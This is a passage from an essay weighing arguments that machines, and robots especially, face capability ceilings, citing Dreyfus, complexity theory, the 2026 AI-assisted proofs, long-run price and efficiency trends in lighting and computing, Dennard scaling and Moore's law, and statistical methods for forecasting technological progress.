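The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised an objection much closer to robotics. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) listed three things that people do and digital programs don't: staying aware of matters at the fringe of attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. A cook does all three when a pan starts to smell wrong during a conversation. Dreyfus argued, roughly, that programs work on explicit facts and rules and that nobody can turn this know-how into that form, so no program can have it.

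In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none exists. This criticism of Dreyfus's logic is fair, but it doesn't show how to write such an algorithm.

A better answer is that one of the premises is false, as neural networks show. A network that recognises faces follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of these is a rule about faces. Its programmers never had to write down what they know about faces, because training adjusted the network's numbers to fit examples. Dreyfus had found a serious problem with programs that people write by hand as explicit rules, which makes it a technology-specific limit in the terms used here.

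Dreyfus's wording leaves open the possibility of intelligent machines. He wrote that progress on the remaining kinds of intelligent activity "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and gave the brain as the only existing prototype. A summary of his later book *Mind Over Machine* also stresses that he did not consider AI fundamentally impossible. He thought that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours. Those requirements would be hard for a robot to meet, but they don't rule out human-like intelligence. He may be partly right, since a machine with no experience of touch may need a lot of practice before it can button a shirt.

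### The mathematics of complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that to build a machine that does what a natural system does, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts the system well enough. The human mind and brain form a complex system, which changes its own makeup and responds to the same input differently depending on context and history. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics cannot adequately model such systems, and conclude that nobody can engineer a machine with general human intelligence.

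Even if they are right about the mathematics, their conclusion follows only if matching a person's performance requires a model of the person, and often it doesn't. A washing machine does the work of a launderer without modelling one. Shah and colleagues observe that many AI systems that outperform people appear to use very different methods. Evolution is an even clearer counterexample, because it produced brains without modelling anything.

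Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case about the world in which a machine has to act. A robot in a crowded station can't calculate where everyone will be in a minute, but neither can a commuter, who gets through by constantly looking and changing course. Correcting errors quickly can often replace predicting well. It works less well when a single error is disastrous, and engineers who can't model a situation will also struggle to guarantee how a robot will behave in it. So I think the argument is more useful as a warning about reliability than as a proof of impossibility.

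### Problems that take too long

A computer may be able to solve a problem in principle but need far too much time. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if every method of solving it takes time that, in the worst case, grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Robots face such a problem whenever they move. The problem, called motion planning, is to find a way for a jointed body to get from one posture to another without hitting anything.

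Suppose a planner divides the range of each joint into 100 positions. An arm with 7 joints then has 10¹⁴ postures, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 28 hours. A humanoid with 30 joints has 10⁶⁰ postures, and checking them all at the same rate would take about 3 × 10⁴³ years. A cleverer method might skip nearly all the postures, so these figures alone don't show that the problem is intractable.

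The proof of intractability relies on specially designed obstacles. If the number of joints can grow without limit, theorists can design a course that a robot can get through only by moving its joints in a sequence that mimics the steps of a computation. Whether the robot can get through then depends on how the computation ends. A planner that quickly solved every such course could also quickly solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time. Hardly any computer scientist believes such a planner is possible, though nobody had proved it impossible when theorists established the result about robots.

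A kitchen is very different from these courses. Many practical planners choose postures at random, discard those that involve a collision, and link neighbouring ones until a chain connects the start to the goal. If the robot has to pass through a gap that contains 1% of all postures, the chance that a thousand random choices all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, however many joints the robot has. If the gap contains only one posture in a trillion, the planner will almost certainly fail. The robot can then move a chair or ask for help, as people do when a sofa gets stuck on the stairs. People can't solve the worst cases either, so the theorem is no reason to expect robots to stay below human level.

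Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply the same kind of reasoning to machine learning. They consider a method that receives examples of how people behave in various situations and must produce a program of limited size that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance. They prove that any method that could always do this in a reasonable time could also solve a large class of notoriously hard problems quickly. Computer scientists generally believe that these problems can't be solved quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data in any practical amount of time.

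This argument has a gap. The theorem concerns a method that must cope with every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns a mathematician could invent to be unlearnable. Engineers need a method that works only for the way people actually behave, which has a great deal of structure, and they choose networks that suit that structure. To extend the proof to real AI, someone would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. Language models already predict human answers to many kinds of question far better than chance, which suggests that much of human behaviour is not among them.

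### What human beings prove

The argument from human beings is that physics must permit whatever people can already do. It is a general reply to claims that some human ability is impossible for any machine, and anyone who accepts that people are physical systems has to accept it. But it leaves open whether engineers can reproduce human abilities with computer chips, whether they can afford to, and whether abilities beyond human level are possible.

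Penrose can accept the whole argument. He thinks the brain's physical activity goes beyond what any computation can simulate, and he suggests that quantum gravity acting in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, explains this. If so, a robot controlled by ordinary chips might never match a person, but a machine that used the same physics still could. Chalmers seems right that readers who reject Penrose's arguments from Gödel have little reason to believe in this physics. Silicon is probably enough to match a person, but the example of human beings doesn't establish that, because people aren't made of silicon.

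An existence proof also doesn't show how to build a machine with the same ability or how much it would cost. Brooks (2017) cites the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons and 7,000 connections biologists had fully mapped about thirty years earlier. A project to simulate the worm from the bottom up was, by its own account, not yet halfway done. If even a complete wiring diagram isn't enough for scientists to reproduce a worm, engineers can't work out how to build a robot nurse just from the fact that human nurses exist. However, engineers don't have to copy biology, and they have seldom done so when building machines to do human jobs.

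Some ceilings above human level certainly exist. Computers can already play draughts (checkers) perfectly, and Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, uses the game as an example of a task where no further improvement is possible. The paper responds to the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who pointed out that no growth in performance will let a machine solve an undecidable problem, such as Turing's problem of telling which programs stop. Yampolskiy agrees, but replies that a machine need not solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He adds that other kinds of computer, such as quantum ones, avoid most limits of complexity. This is too optimistic, because no known quantum method quickly solves the hardest solvable problems.

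Google DeepMind makes an explicit planning assumption about this. Shah and colleagues assume "no human ceiling", meaning that AI will not stop improving at a task once it equals the best person at it. They offer three reasons:

- AI has already surpassed people at several tasks. Besides chess, their examples include the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Go, and predicting the shapes of proteins.
- AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks.
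- They know of no principled argument that progress will stop at human level.

Their evidence for the last point is mainly their own unsuccessful search, and they call it "somewhat anecdotal". Such a search is weak evidence if few people have looked, but philosophers have been producing candidates since at least 1961, and none of those above shows that human level is a limit. A ceiling at exactly that level would also be a coincidence, since nothing in Gödel's theorem or in the hardness of motion planning refers to people.

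The assumption is also useful to Shah and colleagues, who want safety methods that still work when people can no longer check an AI system's output unaided. A safety team is right to make the assumption under Sandberg's rule of designing for the most awkward possibility, but that isn't additional evidence that it is true. The paper's examples also come from games, quizzes and science, where a computer can do the whole task without a body.

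### The proofs of 2026

Creative mathematics was long a favourite example of something machines could never do, but in 2026 AI severely tested that claim. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether their solutions can break down was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had fully formulated it in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a paper proving a stronger result, that according to the equations a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force.

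The same day, Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that members of the Lean community certified within a day that the proof was valid and proved the right statement.

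Both problems are now solved, and anyone who thought a machine could not contribute the decisive steps of a great proof was wrong. The Riemann hypothesis is an especially good test because mathematicians had explained in advance why it would be hard to prove. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao was fairly sure that a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

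People still did part of the work. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered the project towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. But Claude then supplied key steps in areas where Alpöge was not yet an expert, and he warned that his own summary of them might make no sense. This makes it hard to dismiss Claude as a tool carrying out its user's ideas.

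It is less clear whether AI can build theories. Mathematicians want proof that a statement is true, but also concepts that explain why. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* gives the example of a calculator, which could not have subtracted three from two before somebody developed the concept of negative numbers. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but thought at first glance that the full proof used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to tell how much of the proof was new theory rather than existing techniques. If it does contain new theory, sceptics will have been wrong about this as well.

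The proofs show how little Lucas's argument restricts machines, though they don't refute him, since he allowed that machines might outdo people at most of mathematics. Lean is a formal system, so by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove some truths, but the Riemann hypothesis was not one of them.

The proofs also don't test physical skill. In mathematics, an AI system can quickly try thousands of flawed arguments, and software such as Lean rejects every step that doesn't follow. A robot learning to carry a glass of water has no equivalent checker. Each real attempt takes time and may break the glass, a simulation may get the friction wrong, and success on one staircase doesn't prove success on the next. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to solve mathematical problems does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that AI could settle the hardest conjectures and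 still struggle to plan a wedding. A robot serving drinks at the wedding would also need physical skills that planning, which is done mostly with words, doesn't require.

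## The record of electricity and silicon electronics

The argument against assuming a ceiling starts from the history of electricity and silicon electronics. Economists and engineers have measured both over long periods, so anyone can check whether they kept improving.

### Electric light

Light has the longest record. Our World in Data's *The price of lighting has dropped over 99.9% since 1700* plots the economist Roger Fouquet's figures for the United Kingdom, in 2000 prices. A million lumen-hours, about as much light as an old 100-watt bulb gives in 26 days, cost around £34,000 in the early 1300s. The price was still £10,000 to £15,000 in the 1700s, but only £2.15 in 2023. It fell about 16,000-fold over seven centuries, or 1.4% a year on average, and most of that proportional fall came in the last two centuries.

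Most of the fall in the price of lighting came from better lamps. According to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*, fuel and electricity became ten times cheaper between 1300 and 2000, while lighting became nearly 1,400 times more efficient. No single kind of lamp improved by nearly that much. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives the filament bulb 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and 14.2 in 1990, a gain of 1.6% a year. The compact fluorescent lamp reached 68 in 1992, and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) have since far exceeded that.

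But this envelope is approaching a physical limit. A watt of light of a given colour contains a fixed number of lumens, so a lamp that wasted no energy could not be made more efficient. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2018 Solid-State Lighting* (2019) puts the practical limit at 255 lumens per watt for LEDs that use a phosphor to turn blue light white, and the theoretical limit at 325 for lamps that mix coloured LEDs directly. The top efficiency class on the European product register starts at 210, which leaves room to improve by a factor of little more than 1.5.

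Progress in LED efficiency already seems to be slowing. The U.S. Department of Energy's later report, *2022 Solid-State Lighting*, fits LED efficiency with logistic (S-shaped) curves. The International Solid-State Lighting Alliance's *SSL Industry Report 2025* finds that only 1% of lamps on the European register were in the top class in November 2025, and that more than half gave less than 110 lumens per watt. Physics is only part of the reason, because governments cut their research funding from about 2023 and some designers now prefer light with a healthier mix of colours to the most efficient kind. The alliance estimates that the world's average lighting efficiency rose from 48 lumens per watt in 2005 to about 100 in 2025, so it could still double if people installed the best existing lamps.

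Light can also get cheaper if electricity does. But extrapolating the past century's gains in lamp efficiency through the next century would give an impossible efficiency.

### Two centuries of calculation

Computing has improved far faster. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices with calculation by hand. One unit of computer power is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds. In 2006 dollars, the cost of a million units fell from around $500 in 1850 to 6 × 10⁻¹¹ dollars in 2006, so a dollar bought about 21% more calculation each year on average.

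The growth rate behind that average rose sharply around 1944. Before then, mechanical calculators improved by around 3% a year, which Nordhaus thinks was close to the average for the whole economy. Calculation per dollar then grew by about 45% a year until 1980, and by about 90% a year from 1980 to 2006. A forecaster in 1940 with ninety years of good data would have missed this acceleration.

The next table shows how the envelope rose as one technology replaced another. Each speed is the median for the machines of that period, given as a multiple of the speed of hand calculation.

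| Period | Main technologies | Median speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1939 | Mechanical and electromechanical calculators | 18 |
| 1940s | Relays, first vacuum tubes | 1,670 |
| 1950s | Vacuum tubes, first transistors | 118,000 |
| 1960s | Transistors | 2.9 million |
| 1970s | Transistors, first microprocessors | 75 million |
| 2000–2006 | Microprocessors | 839 billion |

A relay is a switch that takes thousandths of a second to operate because its metal contact has to move. A vacuum tube switches a current without moving parts, but it runs hot and burns out. A transistor does the same job in a small piece of solid material, though early builders had to wire transistors together one by one. An integrated circuit avoids that by printing the transistors and their wiring on one chip. Transistor computers enter Nordhaus's data in 1956 and the last vacuum-tube machine dates from 1961, so engineers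 had a working successor before they gave up the old technology.

Since 2006 the best data come from graphics processors, chips that perform many simple operations in parallel and now run most AI. Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* shows that a dollar bought about 500 million operations a second in 2008 and over 50 billion in 2022, a rise of 39% a year. Such figures leave out electricity and cooling, as Our World in Data notes in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). They also count 32-bit arithmetic, while AI mostly uses shorter numbers, which chips process faster.

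Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of the AI chips customers bought, adjusted for numerical precision, rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An analyst who had data for only the first six quarters might have concluded that progress had reached a plateau.

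The price of computation is still falling fast, but not as fast as in the 1990s. At Nordhaus's rate for 1980 to 2006, calculation per dollar doubled about every 13 months. The comparison is rough because the two series measure different machines, but Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, also found that the decline in cost had slowed since the mid-2010s.

Energy efficiency has improved similarly. ENIAC, the American vacuum-tube computer of 1946, drew about 150 kilowatts and made 5,000 additions a second, or 30 joules per addition. Nvidia's H100 uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation. That is about 45 doublings of efficiency in 76 years, or one every 1.7 years. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey reports a slowdown here too. Efficiency at full load doubled every 1.6 years over the whole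 computer age in the original study, but only every 2.6 years after 2000. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) puts the doubling time for supercomputers between 2008 and 2023 at 2.29 years. AI chips improve slightly faster, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which is a doubling in about two years.

### Why clocks stopped getting faster

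The clearest plateau in the history of electronics is in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. The median computer in Nordhaus's data ran at 8 million cycles a second in the 1980s and at 1.8 billion, or 1.8 gigahertz, in 2000–2006. Twenty more years of growth at the latest rate would have brought clock speeds to about 450 gigahertz. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, almost exactly the 2000–2006 median.

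Clocks had sped up because of a rule called Dennard scaling, after the engineer Robert Dennard. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of the voltage and the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage in the same proportion:

- The capacitance falls to 0.7 and the square of the voltage to 0.49.
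- The smaller transistor switches faster, so the frequency can rise by a factor of 1.43.
- Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 0.49 of what it was.
- Each transistor also takes up 0.49 of the area, so the chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre than before.

Each generation of chips therefore had twice as many transistors in the same area, running over 40% faster, without extra heat.

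This worked only as long as the voltage could fall. A transistor switches on above a certain threshold voltage, and lowering that threshold makes it leak more current when it is off. The insulating layer that controls the current had also thinned to a few atoms, and current leaks through layers that thin. Supply voltages stopped falling, and Markov reports that they settled between 0.5 and 2 volts. If the voltage stays fixed in the example above, power per transistor doesn't fall, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation. Koomey dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2000 and Markov to about 2004.

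The chip industry's official roadmap, a consensus of experts, initially forecast 10-gigahertz processors for the 45-nanometre generation, but those chips ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. In 2004 Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have been too awkward to cool. The experts overestimated clock speed by a factor of about three because they had extrapolated a trend that depended on falling voltages.

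No fundamental law had stopped clock speeds from rising. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that the energy used per computation could in theory fall by a factor of 10¹¹. Koomey reports in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* that about a quarter of a century later, engineers had achieved a factor of less than 10⁵. Clock speeds levelled off while most of the physically possible improvement remained unachieved, so a distant physical limit does not guarantee steady progress towards it.

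Designers found other ways to increase performance, first by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores at 80% of the original frequency and voltage use about 1.02 times the original power (2 × 0.8³), but can do 1.6 times the work if it can be divided between them. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, no number of cores will make it more than ten times faster.

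Specialised chips helped even more. Markov cites single-purpose chips that sped up simulations of biological molecules 100-fold and made video decoding 500 times more energy-efficient. Such chips cost a lot to design and often cannot adapt to new methods. AI suits this approach very well, because neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel and with low precision. In Epoch AI's list of chips, the top speed of Nvidia's processors rose about 7-fold for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic between 2016 and 2025, but about 120-fold for the 16-bit operations that AI uses. Programs that need precise arithmetic or have to run in sequence therefore can't benefit from much of AI's recent progress in hardware. Chip designers also can't keep shortening numbers for long, because there is little left to cut after 4 bits.

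Software has added to these gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given score on AI tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen five- to tenfold a year. This estimate combines the effects of better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces such as competition. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of its AI chips had grown 2.6-fold. What users get can therefore grow rapidly even when one component plateaus.

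### Predicted ends of Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. The popular figure of 18 months lies between the two. People have often predicted that this growth, or the performance gains that came with it, would end. Markov's review and *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, a 1997 forecast by the Microsoft researchers Bell and Gray, record several such predictions.

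| Date | Expected obstacle | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Wires, rather than transistors, would limit fast chips | Chipmakers went from 4 layers of wiring in 2000 to as many as 16 |
| 1997 | Density gains would slow or end around 2010 | Manufacturers were extending the same lasers to 14-nanometre chips by 2014 |
| 1999 | Long wires would prevent designs from growing beyond modules of about 50,000 standard cells | By 2010, software could lay out much larger designs |
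| By 2014 | Executives at Microsoft and IBM declared the multicore era over | Highly parallel chips came to dominate AI |

These predictions mostly identified real problems. Wires did become a bottleneck, and Markov reports that 50 to 80% of the logic gates in fast chips only boost signals along them. The mistake was to assume that a problem with no known solution could not be solved. But the engineers who worried about heat before 2004 were right, and writers tend to remember the warnings that look foolish, so the table is a poor basis for estimating how often such warnings fail.

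Where Moore's law stands in 2026 depends on whether one counts transistors per chip or per square millimetre. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, almost exactly Moore's two-year pace. But the H100 is also far larger, at 814 square millimetres against 12, so transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.7 years.

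Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100 of two years earlier. This keeps pace with Moore's law, which predicts a doubling in that time, but only if the two pieces of silicon joined in Blackwell's package count as one chip. Each piece is about as large as the printing machines allow and has 104 billion transistors, only 30% more than the H100. Two pieces also cost users more than one, because they take twice as much material and power.

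The computation used for AI is growing much faster than chips improve, because companies are buying more chips. Epoch AI reports that the power needed to train leading models was doubling every year as of 2025. Chips are also becoming 40% more efficient each year, so computation can grow 2.8-fold a year, with about two-thirds of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) coming from greater electricity use. This growth can stop even if chips keep improving, for example because of a shortage of power stations or investors.

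### Bell and Gray's forecast for 2047

Bell and Gray thought it safe to predict that computers in 2047 would be at least 100,000 times more powerful than those in 1997. If progress continued at 60% a year, they would be 10 billion times more powerful. Bell and Gray called the forecast conservative because it assumed no major discontinuities and no inventions such as quantum computing.

Chips reached Bell and Gray's speed milestones early. They expected 100 trillion operations a second, enough to render the film *Toy Story* in real time at full resolution, in about 2030. In Epoch AI's list, Nvidia's V100 passed that mark in 2017 for 16-bit numbers, and the Chinese company Biren's BR100 did so in 2022 for 32-bit numbers. They also thought that computers could match their estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁵ operations a second, by 2047. AMD's MI300X exceeded that speed in December 2023, again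 with 16-bit numbers. However, Bell and Gray had imagined a wearable computer, and these chips are made for data centres.

Performance per dollar is a stricter test, because it excludes progress that comes from building bigger and more expensive chips. A rough estimate can link the series above:

| Period | Gain per dollar | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2006 | 240 | Nordhaus's rate for the years after 1995 |
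| 2006–2008 | 1.9 | The graphics-chip rate, to fill the gap |
| 2008–2022 | 100 | Graphics chips |
| 2023–2025 | 2.5 | AI chips sold |

Multiplied together, these give a gain of roughly 110,000. The estimate combines figures for personal computers and AI chips, and could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Even so, computing has probably reached the "safe" figure for 2047 22 years early. Growth of 60% a year would have produced a gain of about 520,000 by 2025, so actual progress is about three years behind the faster path. If growth continues at the recent rate of 49% a year, that gap will widen, and the total gain will be about 700 million by 2047, well short of 10 billion.

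Bell and Gray's predictions about what computers would do with this power were less accurate. They expected spoken commands to work on every device with electronics by 2010, including toys and household appliances, but few appliances had them by then. Bell had already noticed that his hardware forecasts were usually too cautious and his software forecasts too optimistic. In 1960 he predicted that speech recognition would make useful progress within 20 years, but it took almost twice as long. Bell and Gray also asked whether useful general-purpose robots for home and office could be built "in this short time", and predicted that specialised appliances would come first, followed by robots that could do a wide variety of jobs.

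### Is electronics the right comparison?

Many technologies have levelled off. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at over 900 kilometres an hour, about as fast as today's airliners. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it, so the plateau is economic, not physical. Large electric motors already turn well over 90% of their electricity into motion and can't exceed 100%. Visualizing Energy's *The price of household heating in England, 1300-2000* finds that the price of warmth fell by almost two-thirds between 1900 and 2000. At one point it rose by about half, as households switched to cleaner but more expensive fuels.

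| Series | Period | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed of airliners | since about 1960 | about 0 |
| Processor clock speed | since about 2004 | about 0 |
| Warmth per pound, England | 1900–2000 | 1.1% |
| Efficiency of filament bulbs | 1883–1990 | 1.6% |
| Calculation per dollar, before electronics | 1850 to about 1940 | about 3% |
| Average efficiency of the world's lighting | 2005–2025 | 3.7% |
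| Energy efficiency of AI chips | recent years | 40% |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% |
| Calculation per dollar | 1980–2006 | 90% |

Someone who picks electronics from this list because it improved so much, and then concludes that technology keeps improving, has assumed the conclusion. This is selection on success, like judging the odds of a lottery by interviewing only winners. It would be the same mistake to pick airliners to prove that robots will stagnate.

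A better way to choose is to ask why a technology improved and whether the reason applies to robots. A bit can be stored in a large switch or a tiny one, and the tiny one is faster, cheaper and uses less energy. Most other products have to deliver a physical amount of something, such as enough heat to warm a room or a seat for each passenger. Bell and Gray repeat the industry's joke that if cars had improved like chips, a Rolls-Royce would go a million miles an hour and cost 25 cents. Their explanation for the difference is that computers depend on the laws of electromagnetism, while most of the physical world obeys Newton's laws for objects with mass.

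A robot's processor can shrink, but a hand that lifts a saucepan has to be about as big and strong as a human hand. The record of computing is therefore good evidence about the robot's processor but weak evidence about its motors and joints, which resemble the slower-improving technologies in the table.

A much faster processor may not make a robot more capable. Foresight Institute describes a visit to the robotics company Willow Garage, where a vision program took 13 seconds to process one image on a standard processor but handled 60 images a second on a graphics chip. This 780-fold speedup took the robot from far slower than a person to somewhat faster. But the faster version detected no more detail and recognised no more objects, and staff said their real bottleneck was software.

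## Fitting trends and testing them on past data

The simplest way to forecast progress from past data is to fit a curve to the data and extend it. Researchers have tested this on dozens of technologies by making forecasts from each point in the record, using only earlier data, and comparing them with what happened next. We therefore know fairly well how large the errors usually are. But a record of rapid growth contains very little information about whether and where the growth will stop.

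### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Let x be the value that steady exponential growth would have reached by a given date, and let K be the ceiling. The standard S-curve, the logistic curve, then has the value

x / (1 + x/K).

While x is much smaller than K, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so the curve starts out almost exponential. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) attributes the later slowdown to an extra term that starts out tiny and eventually dominates, representing an effect such as overcrowding.

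| Exponential (x) | With a ceiling of 100 | With a ceiling of 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 30 | 23 | 29 | 26% |
| 100 | 50 | 91 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 | 450% |

At x = 10, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the value by only 9%. Suppose a forecaster at that point reads 9.1 on an instrument accurate to within 10%. The true value could be anywhere from about 8.2, which implies a ceiling of 46, to 10, which implies no ceiling. Even this assumes that the forecaster knows the exponential exactly. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and an exponential with a slightly lower rate can fit data that bend slightly.

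It follows from the formula that the percentage by which the curve falls short of the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 9.1 out of 100, for example, it is 9.1% below. If noise hides any gap smaller than 20%, the bend can't be detected until the technology has reached a fifth of its ceiling. By then the exponential is only two doublings away from the ceiling.

Fitted trends can mislead sceptics as much as optimists, because an S-curve fitted to noisy data may show a ceiling that doesn't exist. Scaling laws, which relate an AI model's error to its data and computation, have a similar weakness, because researchers have to estimate the lowest possible error from results well above it. When the ceiling is known from physics, as it is for the lumens in a watt of light, forecasters can put that value into the formula instead of estimating it, but nobody has such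 a figure for skill.

### Hindcasts on dozens of technologies

A hindcast tests a forecasting method by using only data up to a past date and comparing the forecast with what followed. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar power, using records of 10 to 39 years. For each possible starting date, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data and measured how far each formula missed the later costs.

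Of the formulas, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year.

The two laws performed similarly because the production of almost everything in the data grew roughly exponentially. If total output doubles every three years, a cost that falls 20% with each doubling also falls 20% every three years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) later compared the two laws' errors and found that they were in the same direction and of similar size in the vast majority of cases.

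If robot makers suddenly multiplied their output, Wright's law would predict that robots get cheaper faster than before, while Moore's law would predict no change in the rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of production departing from exponential growth to show which law would be right.

One of the six formulas, which Nordhaus proposed, combined the two laws. It matched past costs well but made large, erratic errors on later ones. With enough adjustable numbers, a curve can fit random variation in the data as closely as it fits the trend, so a close fit to past data is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

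Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, worked out how wide the error bars on such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each year it moves by an average step plus a random shock. The shocks don't fade, so each new forecast starts from the latest cost. They made every forecast they could for 53 technologies from six years of data at a time, 6,391 in all, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as their theory predicted. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no detectable bias, but over longer periods progress was slightly slower than forecast.

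So trends in cost tend to persist for a decade or more. The data include several sudden changes of trend, but these were too small and rare to make forecasting useless. However, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. Dropping them is reasonable for forecasting a technology with an established record of improvement, but nobody can be sure that a new kind of robot will have such a record. Both studies also forecast the cost of a unit, and a robot arm may halve in price without getting any better at handling objects.

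### How forecast errors grow

Let s be the typical size of the yearly shocks (the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost), m the number of past yearly changes in the record, and τ the number of years ahead. If the shocks are independent of each other, the variance of the forecast error is

s² × (τ + τ²/m).

For short records, a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) allows for uncertainty about s. The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate, which adds to the error in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast period is as long as the record. For a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket equals 30 if the record contains five past changes and 13 if it contains 33.

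The squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as this formula predicts. One reason is that good years tend to follow good years, and bad years bad ones. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with a number θ, which they set to 0.63 to match the errors they observed. The variance is then

s² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²).

They applied it to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The logarithm of the price had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, with s = 0.15 and m = 33. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the calculation goes as follows:

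- τ + τ²/m is 25.76.
- The square bracket is 2.62 × 25.76 − 1.26, or 66.2, and dividing by 1.397 gives 47.4.
- Multiplying by 0.15² gives a variance of 1.07, so the standard error is 1.03.
- The central forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or 15 cents a watt.
- Two standard errors amount to a factor of 7.9 in either direction, so the 95% range runs from 2 cents to $1.18.

The top of the forecast range is about 60 times the bottom, even with more than three decades of data on a product that had improved enormously. The forecast gave a chance of about 5% that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Farmer and Lafond also found that the fastest-improving technologies had the largest yearly shocks, so faster progress doesn't make a technology easier to predict.

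The random walk has no ceiling, and the range allows only for the kinds of setbacks and lucky runs that occurred in the data. A planner can use the formula to estimate how far an ordinary trend may stray over the next decade or two, but not to tell whether the trend is about to end.

### An exponential and an S-curve for AI

AI forecasters have a much shorter record to work with. A dispute in early 2026 is a good test of their methods, because the two sides fitted different curves to the same measurements, and new measurements soon followed.

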